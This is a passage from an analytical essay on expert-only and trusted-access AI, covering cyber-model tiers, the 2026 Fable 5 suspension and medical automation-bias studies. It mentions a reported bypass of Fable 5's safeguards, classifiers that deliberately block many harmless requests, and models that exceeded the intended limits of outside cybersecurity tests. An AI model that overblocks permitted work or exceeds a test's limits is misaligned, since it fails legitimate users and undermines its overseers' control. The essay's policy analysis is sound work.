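OpenAI started a similar programme two months before Project Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, February 5, 2026) explains that the company wanted to know more about its users because a request to find flaws in "my code" could come from the code's owner or from someone planning an attack, and the request may not show which. A filter that checks only the request will therefore either hinder many defenders or help some attackers.

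By May 7, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company offered three levels of access:

- GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, for general use
- GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for verified defenders who analyse malicious software or check fixes, among other tasks
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for specialized work such as authorized attacks, with stronger verification and monitoring

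OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test. So at both companies, the main benefit of vetting was fewer restrictions rather than a better model. When a request was blocked, Anthropic usually passed it to an older model, while OpenAI's standard version might refuse or offer safer help.

From June 1, OpenAI also required members with access to its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing. Such rules matter because anyone who takes over a vetted account gets its privileges without passing any check. Anthropic's November comparison of models includes a GPT-6 Cyber, so the May line-up is no longer OpenAI's newest.

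### Checking trustworthiness instead of competence

Trusted-access programmes mostly check who the users are, what they intend to do and which organization is responsible for them, whereas a medical licence mainly certifies competence. An applicant for Defense Access does not have to pass an exam or show that they can tell when Claude has misread a piece of malware.

Skill does count in the Red Team tier. An in-house team can submit security certifications with its application, or instead submit published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar credential needs at least two certified testers. This evidence probably serves as much to confirm that applicants do this work as to show that they do it well.

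The reasons for rejecting an applicant are even less like those of a medical board, because they could exclude someone who is excellent at the work. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October, lists the risk that an organization would pass the capabilities on or be compelled to share them. It also mentions extra caution towards organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

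Medical licensing boards worry mostly about mistakes, because doctors rarely want to hurt their patients, while a developer that removes safeguards against cyberattacks for vetted users worries mostly about intent. A pharmacist's licence would therefore be a reasonable condition for using a hospital's dosing assistant, but a poor one for using a model that could help design a poison.

Trusted access also need not lower the safety bar. If vetting prevents as much misuse as the missing safeguards would have prevented, the risk to everyone else stays the same. Whether it does depends on how many users there are, how many of them are malicious and how capable those few are:

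expected successful misuse = users × malicious share × chance that a malicious user succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer releases a model without safeguards to 10 million members of the public. If one in 10,000 is malicious, and 1% of those 1,000 people succeed, there are 10 successful attacks. If the developer instead gives the model to 10,000 experts, and the same share are malicious, there is one malicious expert. With a 20% chance of success, that expert would carry out 0.2 successful attacks on average.

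Each expert is 20 times as dangerous as a member of the public, but the expected number of attacks falls by 98% because there are far fewer users. If the programme grew to 500,000 experts with no effective vetting, the expected number would return to 10. Vetting that kept out 90% of malicious applicants would reduce it to 1. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need its most advanced cybersecurity tools, so the quality of vetting will matter much more than it did with 50 partners.

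### Help for novices and help for experts

Developers also consider the user's skill when they set thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets one risk level for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and a higher level for models that could enable experts to create a highly dangerous new one. Novices far outnumber experts, but an expert may be able to do much more damage.

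Anthropic's second biology threshold, CB-2, covers more serious risks than its first, and the company tests how much its models add to the work of expert teams. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In each of two research scenarios, at least 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

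Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, a writer who analyses new AI models, agreed, but wanted to know what result would have crossed the threshold. Without a stated number, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer is applying a rule or making a judgment each time.

The same tests suggest why a user's skill matters to misuse. Mythos 5.2 cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. A novice might follow the flawed advice and get nowhere, while an expert could discard it and use the rest.

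The two kinds of threshold therefore call for different responses. If a model is dangerous mainly because it helps novices, giving experts an unrestricted version adds little risk, since they could already do most of what it makes possible. If it also gives experts a dangerous new ability, their qualifications are no longer reassuring, and the developer has to rely on vetting, monitoring and safeguards that stay on for everyone.

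### A proposal for three tiers run by regulators

For now, developers make most of these decisions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities. Those companies also sell the models, so they gain from approving good customers and lose revenue by delaying access.

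Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, would have independent evaluators such as national AI safety institutes define the categories and govern access. Their proposal has three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Capability | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Learning | Education and training | Deliberately limited | Anyone, even anonymously, with downloadable weights |
| 2. Exploration | Research, development and business | Substantial, but below the frontier | Registration, identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability |
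| 3. Frontier | The work with the most serious consequences | At or near the frontier | Vetted organizations and purposes, with full records and no public weights |

An evaluator would place a system in a tier on each of four measures: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and its intended use and record of safety. The highest of the four decides:

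*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>consequence</sub>, *T*<sub>use and safety</sub>)

A developer could not get a powerful model into tier 1 by labelling it educational, because its capability alone would put it in tier 2 or 3. A fairly weak model that acts for long periods without supervision could also end up in tier 3. Toh and Jain also want a ceiling on capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however well vetted its users are.

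Taking the maximum is cautious, but it treats accidents and misuse as if they needed the same remedy. A simple program that controls part of a power grid could be placed in tier 3 because a failure would be serious. The people who depend on the grid need evidence that the program works and that its operators are competent. Checking the operators' identities would do little to protect them if nobody could use the program to attack anything else.

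The scheme would probably also be stricter than current practice. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, a frontier model, but tier 3 is only for vetted organizations and purposes. Regulators could allow public access to Fable only by treating the model and its safeguards together as a separate, less capable system. Toh and Jain would let a good safety record widen access within a tier, but not move a system to a lower tier than its capability requires.

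Toh and Jain acknowledge that their plan depends on institutions and evaluation methods that are still young, and that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. They also expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish theirs regardless, so they think regulators could slow the spread of frontier models and make it more expensive, but could not stop it.

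## The case against expert-only access, and whether restrictions hold

Toh and Jain accept some concentration of capability as a drawback of restricting frontier models. Opponents of expert-only access think that drawback is too great. They argue that whoever picks the experts gains power over everyone else, and will tend to pick large, well-connected organizations. Small organizations and other countries would then have weaker tools against the same attackers. Some opponents also resent the implication that ordinary adults cannot judge risks for themselves.

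### Who objects, and to what

Some critics care more about who decides to restrict a model than about the restriction itself. After Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO it was deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Bengio wanted ways for governments or third parties to review the technology. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, worried that a private company controlled a model with such far-reaching effects.

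The US government's intervention in June also drew an objection from Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes her on how officials were choosing who could use the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Trahan has co-written a bill to regulate AI, so she seems to want restrictions with a legal basis. Bengio's complaint is compatible with that position.

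The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warns that AI could turn from a mass-market product into a scarce resource controlled by a handful of actors. It argues that talk of existential risk helps justify restricting access to the best models, and that a move away from open source makes independent audits harder. Outsiders who cannot examine a model have to rely on its developer's figures to judge whether it meets a safety standard.

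Open weights may not reach the people who most need them, though. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, makes this point in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026). An openly licensed system can still be out of reach for most people because they lack the data, computers and expertise needed to run it. A rural hospital with one IT technician gains little from permission to download a very large model.

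Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported in May that the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, which top US banks already had. The White House opposed wider access at the time. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, said European banks were among the most alarmed because they are closely interconnected and still rely on ageing software. OpenAI, by contrast, was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses and governments.

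Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested more charitably that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had a track record the EU's AI Office lacked. That could explain Anthropic's preference for the UK's evaluators, but it doesn't help a bank that needs to find its own flaws.

One objection to expert-only access is that it is paternalistic, a complaint people have long made about drug regulation. In 1988, AIDS activists from ACT UP demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Someone who has managed their own kidney disease for twenty years could similarly demand access to a dosing assistant that only hospitals may use. The objection is much weaker for a model that finds security flaws, because developers restrict it mainly to protect other people from its users.

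### The executive order and the suspension

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order did not authorize compulsory licensing.

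The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. These operators include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a compulsory power instead, imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

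Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, 10:21 pm in London. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes politicians across Europe who saw the suspension as proof that Washington could switch off technology they depended on. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5.

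Abruptly withdrawing a model can also endanger patients. If a British hospital had built its dosing assistant on Fable 5, it could have switched that night to another Anthropic model, since those still worked. But it would have tested the assistant with Fable 5, so its pharmacists would have had to choose between an untested version and no assistant. A hospital's safety evidence should cover what staff will do if the model is withdrawn.

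Europeans disagreed about the remedy, and none of their proposals would have restored a hospital's access that weekend. The Decoder reported that some wanted heavy joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the University of Oxford, favoured smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries.

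### The partial return and GPT-5.6 Sol

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" on June 26. About 200 firms had been using Mythos models through Project Glasswing earlier that month. More than 100 US institutions regained access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

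OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. At the government's request, the company first released the model only to roughly 20 partners, each of which the government had approved individually (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*).

OpenAI complied but objected, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as a short-term step that it thought gave the best chance of a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI has a financial reason to object, since it loses sales while a model is restricted, but that doesn't make its point about defenders wrong.

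The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some US organizations and was still working with the government on access for its other partners. Those were to include ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 was about to join Glasswing.

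OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the general public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began (Quartz, 2026). The Commerce Department approved the launch after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests. The Decoder noted that there were still no binding standards for releasing such models.

### Nationality and approval as criteria

The June 12 order restricted access by nationality, regardless of expertise. As written, it would have barred a foreign engineer who had helped build Fable 5 but let an untrained American teenager keep using it. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

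Expertise probably played a part on June 26, since the organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 defended networks or ran infrastructure. But they needed official approval, which an equally skilled foreign partner did not get. OpenAI did not name its roughly 20 customers, so outsiders could not check what the government had approved them for.

The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether trained users are safer, because a pharmacist's nationality doesn't affect whether they will notice a wrong dose. Nationality is somewhat relevant to a fear of foreign spies, but it is a crude test, because few foreign users are spies and a spy could use an American's account.

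Opponents of expert-only access can cite Glasswing to argue that once a list of approved users exists, the people who control it can change the criteria. Glasswing began as a programme for organizations whose software many people depend on. Two months later, a government official was deciding which of them could use the model.

### What the bypass showed

Anthropic tested less capable models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things that had caused alarm about Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but independent experts reached a similar conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity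 review* (2026).

If other models can do the same work, restricting one model prevents much less harm than that model could be used to cause. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that attackers who got around Fable 5's safeguards could carry out 100 attacks a month with it, and that 90 of those were already possible with other public models. Suspending Fable 5 would prevent at most 10 attacks a month, while every defender who used it would have to find a substitute.

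Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. More than a hundred security and technology executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google signed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders should assume their adversaries already have frontier models or ones almost as powerful.

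The signatories' two main claims are in tension. If other models can do what Fable 5 does, defenders could have used those models instead, and the suspension did them little harm. Both claims can be true only if Fable 5 was no better than other models at the disputed task but better at other parts of a defender's work.

The argument is also weaker for Mythos 5. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos models, which were limited to vetted partners, could turn a demonstrated flaw into a fully autonomous attack. A ban on Mythos 5 therefore kept more from attackers, if any could have obtained it, but also took more from the vetted defenders using it.

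Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model resist every jailbreak, a technique for getting around safeguards, and it did not promise that Fable 5's safeguards would never fail. It argues that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. By June 30, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

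Since some safeguards will fail, a regulator needs a way to judge how much a given failure matters. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

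If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass that led to the suspension would score low on the first of these.

Restricting a model to experts does not prevent every accident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had exceeded the intended limits of cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners. Vetting checks only the people who use a model, so the model could still do something they did not intend and harm bystanders.

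### The cost of blocking legitimate requests

Anthropic's cautious classifiers block some harmless requests by design. The company calls this a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added after the June suspension blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

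Because attackers are rare, a wide margin can block many other people's questions for each extra attacker's question it stops. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model receives a million security questions, of which 1,000 come from attackers. Moving from a narrow margin to a wide one raises the share of attackers' questions blocked from 90% to 99%, and the share of everyone else's from 1% to 10%.

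| Margin | Attackers' questions blocked | Legitimate questions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 900 | 9,990 |
| Wide | 990 | 99,900 |

Widening the margin stops 90 more malicious questions and 89,910 more legitimate ones, or about 1,000 legitimate questions for each malicious one. That might be worthwhile if a single answer could help someone shut down a power grid, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from another model.

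The same choice would arise with the home version of the dosing assistant. A question about how much of a sedative is dangerous is far more likely to come from a worried carer than from a poisoner. If the assistant refuses to answer, the carer may guess, which puts the father with dementia at risk.

Figures from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) give some idea of what unapproved security professionals lose. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, has a lower tier called Blue and a higher tier called Red. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login.

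| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Attackers also want help with these tasks, so the public version's low figure is partly deliberate and is not a rate of mistaken refusals. But a self-employed tester with a client's written permission gets almost no help with this work unless OpenAI approves them for the higher tier. The lower tier hardly helps, because it removes the external filters but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. It is meant for more routine defence, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software.

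OpenAI acknowledged in June that its safeguards might block or delay legitimate work, and said it would use the preview to find out how often. About 20 government-approved partners could report problems in their own work, but their reports were unlikely to show how the safeguards would affect a student or a two-person security firm.

Approved users can also lose access. In August, several individual users wrote on OpenAI's community forum that they had lost their Blue access without warning. In the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user described reapplying on the advice of customer support and learning that they were now ineligible. Support staff then said they could not change the result. On a help page, OpenAI apologizes for an error in its verification process, says it removed access from the affected individual accounts, and warns that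 reapplying does not guarantee approval.

The users' reports are unverified, and OpenAI may have removed people it should never have approved. But even a justified removal can interrupt an investigation. A large company probably has a contact at OpenAI who can look into the removal, while an individual may have only a support form.

### How long a restriction can last

A restriction on one developer's model loses most of its value when an equally capable model becomes available without safeguards. Such a model is most likely to be open-weight, because nobody can withdraw open-weight models after release and users can often remove their safety training.

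In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by about three months on average. That estimate covers general ability and predates Mythos, so the gap in cybersecurity may be longer. Stamos thought Chinese open models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws, but he did not estimate the gap in months.

Competitors may catch up on some tasks sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected. By June 26, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. But in OpenAI's tests, Sol did not build a complete working attack on Chrome or Firefox on its own, so it may have matched Mythos on only part of the work. OpenAI also released Sol with safeguards, which an open-weight developer might not do.

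A short lag makes interruptions harmful to defenders. If they have a three-month head start, a two-week suspension like the one for Mythos 5 uses up about 15% of it, unless they have a good substitute. The June order may therefore have weakened the policy of giving defenders first access, even if it kept the model from some attackers.

### What defenders did with the time

Supporters of staged release can reply that a few months are worth having if defenders use them to fix flaws. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but it is unclear how many have been fixed on the computers people use.

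OpenAI's results from August benefit the public, but they also don't yet show how much safer anyone is. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google fixed a high-severity flaw that OpenAI reported. OpenAI also found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database, and over 400 in the core of a widely used operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. It was still working with others to disclose and repair those.

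Whether broader access would speed up the repairs depends on what is delaying them. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can check and fix 20 flaws a month. If ten times as many people use a powerful model to search it, the volunteers will receive many more reports, some of them duplicates, but will still fix only 20 a month. They would gain more from help with checking reports and writing fixes. The June 2 executive order called for a clearinghouse to provide some of this help by coordinating searches for flaws, confirming the flaws found and deciding which to fix first.

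Broader access would help more with systems that nobody else is examining. A rural hospital benefits when a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in its operating system, as long as someone there installs the update. But no partner will look at the program a contractor wrote in 2014 to connect the hospital's pharmacy to its patient records. If that connection fails or an attacker changes the data, the dosing assistant may receive the wrong kidney results. The hospital needs its own staff or a trusted firm with access to a capable model to search that program for flaws.

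In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. This could do more for a small hospital than open weights would, because it includes help with using the model. But it doesn't answer the objection about power, because OpenAI still decides who qualifies.

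In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a letter warning of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more common, according to *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026). The companies sell AI and security products, so they benefit from urgency, but the warning is consistent with how fast other developers have been catching up. If attacks become far more common before small hospitals have repaired their systems, early access will mostly have protected the organizations that received it and the users of the software they fixed.

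## Does training make people safer users of AI?

Limiting a tool to experts prevents accidents only if they catch more of its errors than other people would. They might do so because they know the subject or because they have been taught how AI goes wrong. Few experiments have measured this difference, though supporters of expert-user exemptions tend to assume it exists. Most of the experiments that come close to measuring it involve doctors.

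### Members of the public with a chatbot

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in which Bean, Payne and colleagues report a trial with laypeople. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Each of 1,298 UK adults read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they suspected. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

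When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of doing so. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

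Part of the problem was that people left necessary information out of their first message, as happened in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but many participants did not list it even after the chatbot had mentioned it.

The trial did not measure how often participants rejected wrong suggestions, but its averages allow a rough estimate. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. If everything they listed came from the chatbot, participants dropped about 44% of the wrong suggestions and nearly a third of the right ones, which is only slightly better than dropping suggestions at random.

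Doctors learn to ask about the symptoms that matter, so they would probably have described the headache better. Training can therefore reduce a tool's errors as well as help people catch them. All three models date from 2024. Newer models would probably do better on the scenarios, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

### Doctors who received planted errors

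*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues of how doctors respond to bad advice. The 44 participating physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In mid-2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

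Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, doctors chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, or 54% using the adjusted difference. Even these figures may overstate how many errors they noticed. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the rest never saw the errors.

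The result shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken it and untrained doctors might have done worse.

These doctors' 73.3% is not directly comparable with the 34.5% for laypeople because the two trials measured different things. In Bean's trial, participants with a chatbot had to describe a problem in their own words to get advice, the chatbot made its own mistakes, and the comparison group had no chatbot. Qazi gave doctors finished recommendations and compared those who received sound advice with those whose advice the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Bean's participants only had to name one relevant condition, whereas the doctors also earned marks for their evidence and next steps.

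### Novices and experts on the same task

A mammography experiment from 2023 offers a better comparison. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had supplied the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

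In the table, a caught error is a correct rating given despite a wrong suggestion. The last two columns show the results of applying those catch rates to a tool that errs 2% of the time, like the dosing assistant in the earlier example.

| Readers | Wrong suggestions caught | Uncaught errors if the tool errs 2% of the time | Tool error rate that would match the very experienced readers' risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
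| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 1.60% | 1.36% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 1.50% | 1.45% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 1.09% | 2% |

Experience clearly helped, but even very experienced readers missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. To give patients the same protection, a tool for inexperienced readers would need an error rate about a third lower than one for very experienced readers. In the invented example at the start, the public's version needed an error rate three quarters lower. All 27 readers were radiologists, so a rule based on profession would treat them alike, although the moderately experienced readers performed much more like the inexperienced ones than the very experienced ones.

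The experiment was small, and clinics would probably soon stop using a product that got 30% of its suggestions wrong. With rarer errors, readers might have caught an even smaller share. Still, the direction of the effect fits other research. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

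Experts also reject more advice that is right. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people with no tutoring background judged whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately. The novices followed the AI's suggestions more readily, so it misled them more often. But the novices were more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right and the experts sometimes rejected its correct suggestions.

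*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports how often people resist wrong AI advice and how often they accept correct advice, though its figures for professionals and non-experts come from different tasks. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, dermatology professionals kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% for non-experts judging art. When they were wrong and the AI was right, the professionals switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. A regulator who looked only at resistance to bad advice would greatly overestimate how safe the professionals were.

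### Complacency among pilots

Aviation researchers described automation bias long before chatbots were in common use. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had non-pilot volunteers do several flight tasks at once while watching an automated engine monitor. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 80% when it varied. Volunteers whose only task was watching the monitor caught failures well in both conditions.

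Professional pilots can also rely too much on automation. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not cure it. They also found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias.

Accountability may help, but writing it into a contract may not be enough. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. A pharmacist who is legally responsible for 300 AI-assisted prescriptions a day may not feel accountable for each one.

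### When the model is better than its supervisor

An AI system can also be better than the person checking it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors up to six difficult cases in late 2023. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

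This gap persists with newer models. In an April 2026 trial that is now part of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US generalist physicians wrote care plans for cases they might refer to a specialist. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but even with it they scored below many AI systems working alone.

The doctors often left out good recommendations the model gave them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the answers the model gave them. Their own ideas were therefore useful as additions to the model's answers, but not as corrections.

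Doctors who check an answer line by line can also miss what it leaves out, such as an urgent blood test, because there is no wrong statement to spot. In the trial's benchmark, across the AI systems tested, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had recommendations with the potential for severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

#### Filling in the formula

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to put measured values into the expected-harm formula. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. CORA, an AI system running on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, then gave them an answer with citations, and they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

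Combining the published counts shows how the doctors' final answers compared with CORA's:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The doctors ended up right in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%. The formula gives an uncaught error rate of 8.3% (0.125 × 0.66). But the doctors also gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. In total, they were wrong 17.4% of the time, which was much better than without CORA but worse than CORA alone.

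Checking reduces the number of errors only if the professional fixes more wrong answers than they spoil right ones:

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × share of right answers spoiled

In this experiment, the doctors caught 34% of CORA's errors but answered wrongly in 10.4% of the cases where it was right. If those rates held, their checking would reduce errors only for a system that was wrong more than about 24% of the time. CORA may sometimes be that unreliable. A Llama 4 version of it was wrong on 38% of free-text questions from case reports published after its training. The figures are hard to compare because the question formats differ, but doctors may well be more useful on unfamiliar cases than on exam questions.

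The margin is much narrower for the dosing assistant. If it errs in 2% of its answers and pharmacists catch 80% of the errors, they prevent 1.6 errors per 100 answers. They would introduce as many errors by wrongly changing only about 1.6% of the correct doses. Their changes might still be worthwhile if they replaced a few dangerous overdoses with many slightly low doses.

#### The argument for leaving the doctor out

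Some doctors and investors conclude that AI should eventually work alone on such tasks. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that adding a human to correct a superior AI would probably make care worse (*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*). Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main evidence, a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion, since Neal Khosla runs a health AI company and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

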